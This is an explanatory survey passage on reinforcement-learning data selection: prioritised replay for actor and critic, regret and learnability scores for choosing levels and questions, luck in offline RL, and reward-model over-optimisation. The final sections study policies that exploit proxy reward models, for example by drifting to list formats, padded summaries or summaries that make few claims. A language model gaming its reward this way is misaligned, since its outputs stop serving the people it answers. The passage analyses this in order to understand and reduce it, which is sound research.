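*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2022) argues that prioritised replay makes this worse. It reasons that a nonzero TD error means the critic is wrong about the current action, the next one or both, because the TD error combines the value errors of the current and next estimates. It then argues that a larger value error makes the actor's gradient diverge further from the correct one, and concludes that the critic should train on transitions with large TD errors and the actor on those with small ones.

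The argument identifies a plausible risk, but several of its steps are weak:

- The first step assumes that a correct critic has no TD error. With random outcomes, this holds only on average.
- Saglam and colleagues prove only that some transitions exist for which a larger TD error means a larger value error, and they acknowledge that this isn't always so. The reverse can fail too, because two wrong estimates can cancel and leave a TD error near zero. An actor that trains on low-error transitions would see such states often.
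- The value error may belong to the next state, in which case the actor's gradient at the sampled state could be correct.
- The proof treats the actor's gradient as proportional to the Q-value itself, whereas TD3 uses the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action.

The difference between value and slope is the most serious of these problems. Suppose an action is a single number a, its true value is −a², and the actor currently chooses a = 1. The true slope there is −2, so the actor should reduce a. A critic that estimates 10 − a² is wrong by 10 everywhere but has the right slope. A critic that estimates a − 2 gives the correct value at a = 1, but its slope is +1, which pushes the actor the wrong way. A value error alone therefore doesn't show that the actor's update is bad. The TD error also measures the critic at the recorded action, which may be far from the one the actor would choose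 now.

### Results of training on low-error transitions

LA3P, the method Saglam and colleagues built on this argument, trains the actor and critic partly on the same transitions, because they reasoned that the critic's value estimates become unreliable if the actor never trains on the same states. With a batch of 256, both networks first train on the same 128 uniformly sampled transitions. The critic then trains on 128 drawn with LAP's priorities, and the actor on 128 drawn with the inverse of those priorities. For three transitions with errors of 4, 1 and 0.5 and α = 0.4, the critic's probabilities are about 47%, 27% and 27%, and the actor's are 22%, 39% and 39%. Because LAP gives all errors of 1 or less the same priority, the actor's share of the sampling favours small errors over large ones but doesn't favour the very smallest.

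Saglam and colleagues compared LA3P with other samplers on eight control tasks, using two actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Each method had ten runs of a million steps. LA3P had the highest average in all eight tasks with TD3 and in six with SAC. The table shows results for four of the TD3 tasks and includes two versions of LA3P that each lack one component.

| Task | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | LAP | LA3P | LA3P without LAP | LA3P without shared transitions |
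|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,029 | 4,104 | 4,653 | 5,197 | 3,409 | 4,432 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,825 | 7,035 | 10,053 | 11,225 | 4,580 | 10,483 |
| Humanoid | 4,802 | 4,916 | 4,998 | 5,131 | 3,585 | 5,059 |
| Walker2d | 3,312 | 3,221 | 3,700 | 4,777 | 3,262 | 4,255 |

In Saglam and colleagues' results, removing LAP reduced performance much more than removing the shared transitions, which they call the most important component. Without LAP, LA3P did worse than uniform replay on all four tasks. Much of LA3P's advantage therefore depends on LAP's corrected loss and priorities, and giving the actor low-error transitions is not enough to make prioritisation work.

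Saglam and colleagues also left out the most informative comparison, which would replace the actor's low-error transitions with uniformly sampled ones and keep everything else the same. LA3P beats LAP, but it differs from LAP in both the actor's low-error transitions and the uniformly sampled half of each batch, so either could explain the improvement. They also chose that fraction using tasks on which they later reported results. LA3P took about 80% longer to run than uniform replay with TD3.

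### Decoupled prioritised replay

Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, select the actor's data by a different criterion. They argue that an actor learns badly from transitions whose recorded actions differ greatly from the actions it would take now. The critic has trained on the recorded actions, so its gradient at a very different action may be a poor extrapolation.

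Decoupled prioritised replay trains the critic with ordinary prioritised replay. For the actor, it draws K candidate batches and compares the recorded actions in each with the actions the actor would now choose in the same states. It fits a normal distribution to the differences and measures that distribution's KL divergence from the noise added to the agent's actions for exploration. The actor trains on the batch with the smallest divergence, which looks most like the current policy's experience.

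Lorasdagi and colleagues tested the method with TD3 on six tasks, with ten runs each. It outperformed both uniform and prioritised replay on most of them and matched uniform replay on LunarLanderContinuous. Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on Ant and HalfCheetah but failed to learn a useful policy on BipedalWalker and LunarLanderContinuous. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it uses the best of four values of K for each task. Even at K = 2, training took about three times as long as with uniform replay, while prioritised replay took a little over twice as long.

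Choosing among batches probably doesn't explain the result. The average of 256 randomly drawn transitions has only a sixteenth of the standard deviation of a single transition. If the divergence behaves roughly like such an average, picking the better of two batches shifts the divergence by about 0.035 of the single-transition standard deviation, and picking the best of five shifts it by about 0.07. This fits Lorasdagi and colleagues' finding that performance didn't consistently improve as K rose from 2 to 5.

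A simpler explanation is that the actor benefits from not receiving the critic's high-error batches. Lorasdagi and colleagues credit the separation of actor and critic batches more than the critic's sampler, since a version with uniform sampling for the critic also learned all six tasks and did better on some. But that version is close to ordinary uniform replay. They don't report a version that prioritises the critic's batches and gives the actor a single uniform batch, which would have tested the simpler explanation directly.

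Prioritised replay also doesn't fail in every study. When Saglam and colleagues used TD3 on the same two tasks, agents with prioritised replay averaged 275 on BipedalWalker and 260 on LunarLanderContinuous, compared with 277 and 275 with uniform replay. High-error batches evidently don't always ruin an actor, and differences in implementation may determine whether they do.

### Good data for one network, bad data for the other

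Despite these gaps, researchers still train the critic and actor on different data. *D-SPEAR* (2026), a method for robotic manipulation, trains the critic on high-error transitions and the actor on low-error ones, combining each with a uniformly sampled set, much as LA3P does.

Prioritizing transitions separately for the actor and the critic is a sound idea, even if the TD error is a crude way to apply it. Suppose the critic values an action at 2 and a reliable target puts it at 10. The transition is useful for training the critic because there is a large error to correct. The same state may be a poor place to train the actor, because the critic's slope there could change completely during the correction. Once the critic has learned the value, it gains little from further training on the transition, but the actor can now use the state safely. A single priority therefore can't rank this transition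 correctly for both networks.

It is still unclear how often this conflict occurs, because neither Saglam and colleagues nor Lorasdagi and colleagues measured the error in the actor's gradient. Researchers could compare the critic's slope with the true slope at each sampled state in an environment small enough to compute the true Q-values. They could check whether the gap grows with the TD error, or with the distance between the recorded action and the actor's current choice.

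## Scores for choosing whole tasks and trajectories

Designers also select units larger than single transitions, such as the task an agent attempts next or the complete trajectories a learner copies. They usually score tasks by estimated regret or a function of the agent's success rate, and trajectories by their return.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Many training environments are generated by a program that builds a new maze or game layout from a random seed. Researchers call each layout a level, and they want an agent that trains on some levels to do well on others it has never seen. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, carried the idea of prioritised replay over to levels. The agent returns to a high-scoring level and plays it again with its current policy, so it trains on new experience. The score of a level is the average size, over the latest episode,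 of

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is again the TD error, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. Aₜ estimates how far the return from step t onwards differed from the agent's prediction. A level therefore scores high if the agent's predictions on it were much too high or much too low.

Jiang and colleagues expected this score to find levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its predictions are wrong. On levels far beyond its ability, the agent always fails and correctly predicts that it will.

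The sampler is rank-based, like one variant of prioritised replay. At the setting used on Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, the probability of drawing a level is inversely proportional to the tenth power of its rank, so the top level receives 99.9% of the score-based draws. Selection this strong probably works only because each replay updates the level's score. For a tenth of its replay draws, the sampler instead picks levels with probability proportional to the time since the agent last played them. Performance improved only when the sampler used both rules.

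With 200 training levels per game, the method raised the average score on unseen levels by 28% over uniform sampling. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In two sets of grid mazes, the sampler moved from easy levels to hard ones without any information about their difficulty.

### Regret and its stand-ins

An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the agent's return. If a solvable maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the agent succeeds three times in ten, its regret is 0.7, ignoring discounting. An impossible maze has a regret of zero, because the best possible agent also gets nothing. Regret is therefore a better guide than low scores, which would lead a designer to choose impossible levels.

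Computing regret requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that the average absolute value error does not generally correspond to regret, and used two other estimates. Positive value loss (PVL) averages Aₜ after setting negative values to zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the agent's predicted value. They warned that PVL is highly biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves.

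Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent succeeds with probability p, and it predicts the same value V throughout the episode. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the error is 1 − V when the agent succeeds and −V when it fails.

| Score | Correct prediction (V = p) | Half-solved level (p = 0.5, V = 0.5) | Mastered level (p = 1, V = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value error | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
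| PVL | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| MaxMC, after at least one success | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| True regret | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0 |

When the agent's predictions are correct, MaxMC equals the regret and the other two scores peak at levels the agent solves half the time. The last column shows a level that the agent always solves but undervalues, perhaps because it can't tell the level apart from harder ones. Its regret is zero, yet all three scores are substantial, and its PVL is higher than that of the half-solved level. The scores also miss solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent. If the agent has never succeeded and expects to fail, all three are zero while the regret is 1.

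### What "No Regrets" found

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot must reach a goal using range readings of its immediate surroundings. Using an agent trained with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. They defined a level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with the success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as levels it solved half the time. They suspect that the agent's value estimates were poor because it saw so little of each level.

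They did not plot the scores against true regret. But regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a score that rises with p tends to favour levels with low regret.

As a result, much of the training went to levels the agent had already mastered. Under Prioritized Level Replay, the agent solved the levels in its buffer about 85% of the time on average, and their mean learnability was 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. Under ACCEL, which also makes random changes to high-scoring levels, the success rate was 94% to 97%.

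Rutherford and colleagues proposed a direct alternative, Sampling For Learnability. At regular intervals, the agent plays thousands of random levels, and the method keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), for training. The agent solved the selected levels 59% of the time, and their mean learnability was 0.22.

The evaluation ran each resulting agent on 10,000 random solvable levels to find the ones where it did worst. It then ran the agent on those levels again and reported only the second result, so that bad luck in the first round would not count against the agent. Sampling For Learnability did better than the existing methods on these levels in JaxNav, in the maze environment Minigrid and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules. On a set of hand-designed Minigrid mazes, most methods did about equally well.

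The problem was mainly in the estimates of regret, since regret itself worked well when the researchers could measure it. In JaxNav, an agent trained on the levels with the highest 1 − p among those known to be solvable matched Sampling For Learnability. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because it selected impossible ones. Replacing MaxMC with learnability in the older methods also improved them.

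The exact shape of p(1 − p) matters less than its being zero at p = 0 and p = 1. In one test, every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 received the same score. This uniform score did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Discarding mastered and impossible levels may therefore account for a large part of the gain.

These findings don't overturn the Procgen results, which came from different games and used the absolute value error. The older scores are also still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes the TD error as a simple and effective score for levels, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) names PVL and MaxMC as the typical choices.

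### Learnability for language-model questions

A maths question with a checkable answer resembles a level whose reward is 1 or 0. In the usual training method, a language model writes several answers to a question and a checker marks each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of those answers, and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

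*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) uses p(1 − p) to avoid such questions. At each training step, it samples about four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the highest-scoring quarter. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixed set.

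| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to reach the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The step counts don't include the extra attempts needed to choose questions. By the paper's timings, these attempts make each PPO step about 27% longer, so the 2.5-fold reduction in steps is closer to a 2-fold reduction in computing time. VinePPO already generates so many answers that the extra attempts make each step only 2.5% longer.

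Foster and colleagues also prove that, for a small update, the expected improvement is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model, provided certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated. Like the bound Li and colleagues proved for the TD error, this one is one-sided. It limits how much the model can improve from training on a low-scoring question, but doesn't guarantee much improvement from a high-scoring one. The proof therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that choosing high-learnability questions maximises the expected improvement. The bound changes for standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. This removes the preference for p = 0.5, although questions with a success rate of 0 or 1 remain useless.

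An experiment in the LILO paper shows that questions can score high on learnability without improving the model much. A model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning was trained further on questions from the same data set that still had high learnability. There were plenty of such questions, but accuracy barely improved. The paper suggests that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. In the GSM8K runs, accuracy approached 95% on the training questions and stayed below 60% on the test questions. LILO made training accuracy rise faster without changing the ratio between training and test accuracy.

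Other developers use different functions of the success rate, p. According to Foster and colleagues, DAPO discards questions that the model always or never answers correctly, while Kimi k1.5 samples questions in proportion to 1 − p. Kimi k1.5's rule has the same weakness as unrestricted regret in JaxNav. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, a model that solves it correctly has a success rate of zero, and the question keeps the maximum score of 1.

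Two methods also use success rates to decide which questions to repeat. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) sets each problem's priority from the model's observed success on it and periodically re-tests solved and unsolved problems, which guards against forgetting. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses questions with a pass rate near 0.5 and has the model write new answers each time. This increased the average size of the advantages and made accuracy rise faster at first, but with heavy reuse accuracy levelled off earlier and ended up about the same as the baseline's.

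### The coin flip

Foster and colleagues give an example of a question on which their score fails: "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" If a new flip decides the right answer at each attempt, the model is right half the time whatever it answers. The question therefore scores 0.25, the highest possible value, however long the model trains. The score has the same flaw as the curiosity reward in the noisy TV problem.

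The reason is that p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, which has two sources. Let q(a) be the probability that the checker accepts answer a. Then

p(1 − p) = Var(q(a)) + E[q(a)(1 − q(a))]

The first term measures how much the model's answers differ in quality, and the second measures how much luck remains once the model has answered. The model can learn only from the differences in quality. The terms are 0.25 and 0 for an ordinary maths question that the model gets right half the time, and 0 and 0.25 for the coin. The upper bound on improvement still holds for the coin, but the expected improvement is zero. Each update still pushes the model towards whichever guess happened to win, and these pushes cancel only on average.

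If the data set instead stores "heads" as the permanent answer, the model can memorise it. The success rate then rises to 1 and the score falls to zero, but the model has learned nothing it can use elsewhere.

Tasks that mix skill and luck are more common than pure coin flips. If the best possible player of a card game wins 60% of the time, the game still scores 0.24 for an agent that plays perfectly. A game that the agent wins 20% of the time scores only 0.16, so a sampler would keep favoring the card game even if the agent could learn to win the other game every time. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with binary outcomes, where the luck term is zero. In other tasks, a researcher could estimate that term by submitting the same answer, or replaying the same actions, several times with different random seeds.

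Another option is to score tasks by how fast success is changing, since the success rate on a task decided by a coin flip stays flat on average. *Prioritized Level Replay* reports results for one such method, which uses the slope of recent returns. On unseen Procgen levels it averaged only 3% more than uniform sampling, compared with 28% for the value-error score, and it did worse than uniform sampling on the game StarPilot. One likely difficulty is measuring the change. If the true success rate is near 0.5 and each estimate uses eight attempts, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is large enough to hide a real improvement of 0.1.

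### Too few attempts

A single estimate of p is also noisy. Suppose a pool holds 100 questions that the model answers correctly half the time and 900 that it answers correctly a tenth of the time. The true learnability is 0.25 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. The sampler keeps every question whose estimated score is at least 0.23.

| Attempts per question | Half-solved questions kept | Hard questions kept | Share of hard questions in the selection |
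|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 162 | 76% |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 54% |
| 8 | 71 | 34 | 33% |
| 16 | 79 | 3 | 4% |

This is regressional Goodhart with a very noisy proxy. With two attempts, a question gets the maximum score if one answer is right and the other wrong, and there are so many hard questions that most of those selected are hard ones answered correctly once by luck. With eight attempts, the number Foster and colleagues used, a third of the selected questions are still there by luck.

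The estimate is also too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/K for K attempts. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects the average but doesn't improve the selection, because raising all scores by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

How much these errors matter depends on whether training reuses the scored answers. In their PPO and GRPO runs, Foster and colleagues trained on the same eight answers they had used for scoring. A hard question in the batch then has both right and wrong answers, so the model receives a signal, though from a sample in which right answers are unusually frequent. If training uses eight new answers instead, a question with a success rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of producing eight wrong ones and therefore no update.

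LILO estimates each question's success rate from scratch at every step. Combining results from several recent steps would reduce the noise without extra attempts, but older results describe an earlier version of the model. Stored priorities in a replay buffer go stale in the same way.

### Lucky trajectories

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. One simple method keeps the trajectories with the highest returns and trains a policy to imitate them, similar to keeping the language-model answers that a reward model rates highest. This assumes that a high return indicates good actions.

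Suppose a data set contains 1,000 one-step trajectories. In 500 of them, the agent took a safe action that always returns 1. In the other 500, it gambled, with a 20% chance of winning 4 and an 80% chance of losing 1. The gamble returns 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 on average, so it is the worse choice. But if 100 of the 500 gambles win, as expected, those wins are the top tenth of the data by return, and a policy that imitates the top tenth always gambles.

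| Trajectories kept | Share that gambled | Average return of the imitating policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.50 |
| Top 60% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Top 30% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Top 20% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 100% | 0 |

Mild selection helps because it removes the losing gambles. Stronger selection also removes safe trajectories but keeps every winning gamble, so the policy gets worse. Keeping only the top tenth produces a worse policy than no selection. More data would not help, because winning gambles would still make up a tenth of the larger set.

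Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this problem in methods that condition on the return. The best known is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return that followed. To use it, one specifies a high return and takes the action it predicts. In their simplest test, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, one of which gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data contain each action equally often, so a third of the trajectories with a return of 1 came from that gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

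They prove that such a policy can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a trajectory reached it gives no extra information about the environment's random outcomes. Returns from gambling fail this condition. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, the gamble wins 20% of the time in the full data and 100% of the time in the top tenth, so the selected data make the gamble look certain to win. Other researchers found an error in an early version of the proof, and the corrected theorem requires a policy that can use the whole history of the episode.

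### Replacing the return with an average

The repair that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, labels each trajectory with the average return of similar behaviour. It works in three steps:

- A network sorts trajectories into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help predict what the environment does next.
- A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
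- The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average, in place of the actual return.

The penalty in the first step keeps the method from putting winners and losers in separate clusters. In the example above, the ideal clusters would be "safe", labeled 1, and "gamble", labeled 0. A winning gamble would then be labeled 0 instead of 4, and requesting the highest return would always produce the safe action.

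They tested ESPER on their gambling task and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the data came from a near-optimal player and half from one that always played in that column, relying on the opponent's mistake. The other game was a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible average score was 1 in every task.

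| Task | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports a Connect Four score for return-conditioning of 0.8 in its results table but at most 0.2 in its text. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24, which suggests the lower figure is right. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the 5 million recorded frames did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

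The results come from three runs per method, on tasks that Paster and colleagues designed to expose this weakness. They point out that the usual benchmarks don't reveal it because they are almost deterministic. On simulated robots, where luck plays little part, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed similarly overall.

Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that learns cautious value estimates, also solved the gambling task. Value estimates average over the good and bad outcomes of the same action, so a lucky return does not make a bad action look good. But learning these estimates brings back the problem of wrong learning targets. ESPER avoids those targets but depends on a good model of the environment and a form of training that is sensitive to its settings.

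Both approaches also need enough recordings of each kind of behaviour. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, a single recorded gamble looks better than the safe action 20% of the time, the average of five gambles about 6% of the time, and the average of twenty about 1% of the time.

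## Reward models under optimisation

Filtering trajectories by return works only if the environment provides a return. No formula measures how helpful an answer is or how well a summary reads, so language model developers ask people to compare outputs and train a reward model to predict their preferences. The policy is then trained on the reward model's scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

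### From comparisons to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single score, r. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if the other answer does, in which case the update moves the two scores towards the annotator's order.

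Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable. Keeping the best answers to each prompt avoids this problem, but keeping the top tenth of a whole data set might mostly select prompts whose scores happen to be high.

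### Filtering, rewarding and distance from the start

Developers can use a reward model's scores to filter answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. One way to filter is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scored of n answers. Developers can show that answer to the user or train the policy to imitate it.

All of these methods move the distribution of answers away from that of the starting policy, π₀. The KL divergence measures how far:

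KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from the new policy π

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the starting policy writes a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and the new policy writes the long one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

A filter that keeps the top tenth of answers to each prompt makes every surviving answer ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, about 2.3. Best-of-10 gives a lower divergence, 1.4, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten samples belongs to the top tenth. If the developer trains the policy on the surviving answers and then filters its new answers, the second round starts from the shifted policy, so the divergence from the original policy can keep growing, as it does in reinforcement learning.

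Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty. The policy maximises its average score minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy, so a larger λ keeps it closer to that starting policy.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero and measured gains in standard deviations.

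The rise and fall of the gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n sampling was

R = d(a − b × d)

where a sets the initial rise and b the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new samples up to n = 60,000.

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has a height of a²/(4b). For a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 1.25. The table converts distances on this example curve into numbers of samples.

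| d | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these coefficients, increasing the number of samples from 147 to 22,000 gains nothing. Losing the whole improvement would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so the compute needed for sampling keeps best-of-n from the worst over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can cover the same distance with far less compute.

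For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

R = d(a − b × log d)

The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b × d. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.7, and the gain falls to zero at d = 7.4. The values of b in the two formulas are not comparable, because b multiplies d in the first and log d in the second. Gao and colleagues doubt that the second formula holds very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. The next section explains the peak mathematically.

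### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while b shrank smoothly. In the example above, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

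At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but about the same gold score. The penalty worked like early stopping, which can still be useful because it may halt the policy before its gold score peaks and starts to fall. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Their formula also predicts the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds. If the coefficients stay the same and k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the final gold reward is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. For a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, the gold reward is 1.2 with one round, 2.6 with two and 4.0 with four. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to fail once the rounds became short enough. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated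 RLHF* (2025) later simulated the procedure with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In the gold-model experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

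Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(2 log m).

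If p is 0.01 and there are 300,000 comparisons, the limit set by the data is 4.2σ, and a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.7σ, a gain of about 12%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The bound shows where further optimisation stops being useful, but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls afterwards.

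Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy without label noise, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The diminishing returns are therefore much better established than the exact curve. They didn't train any policies, only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed one, so the formula remains untested for the large shifts that reinforcement learning can produce.

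### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, a group of them might expose answers that exploit only one model's mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five and combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score a flawed answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a sound answer 1.8. The flawed answer ranks higher if the scores are averaged, by 2 to 1.8, but the sound answer ranks higher if only the lowest score is used, by 1.8 to 1. The sound answer also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because this reduces the flawed answer's score from 2 to 0 and leaves the sound answer's unchanged.

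The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and flipped 25% of the preference labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the ensemble mean still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. This fits the early-stopping account, because a weak penalty is enough when the reward model remains reliable further from the initial policy.

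Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue.

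Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds were more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the mean score of a pretraining ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

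Even the more varied ensembles shared serious errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims is rarely wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. In the earlier example, if all five members had given the flawed answer a 6, no rule for combining their scores could have revealed the flaw.

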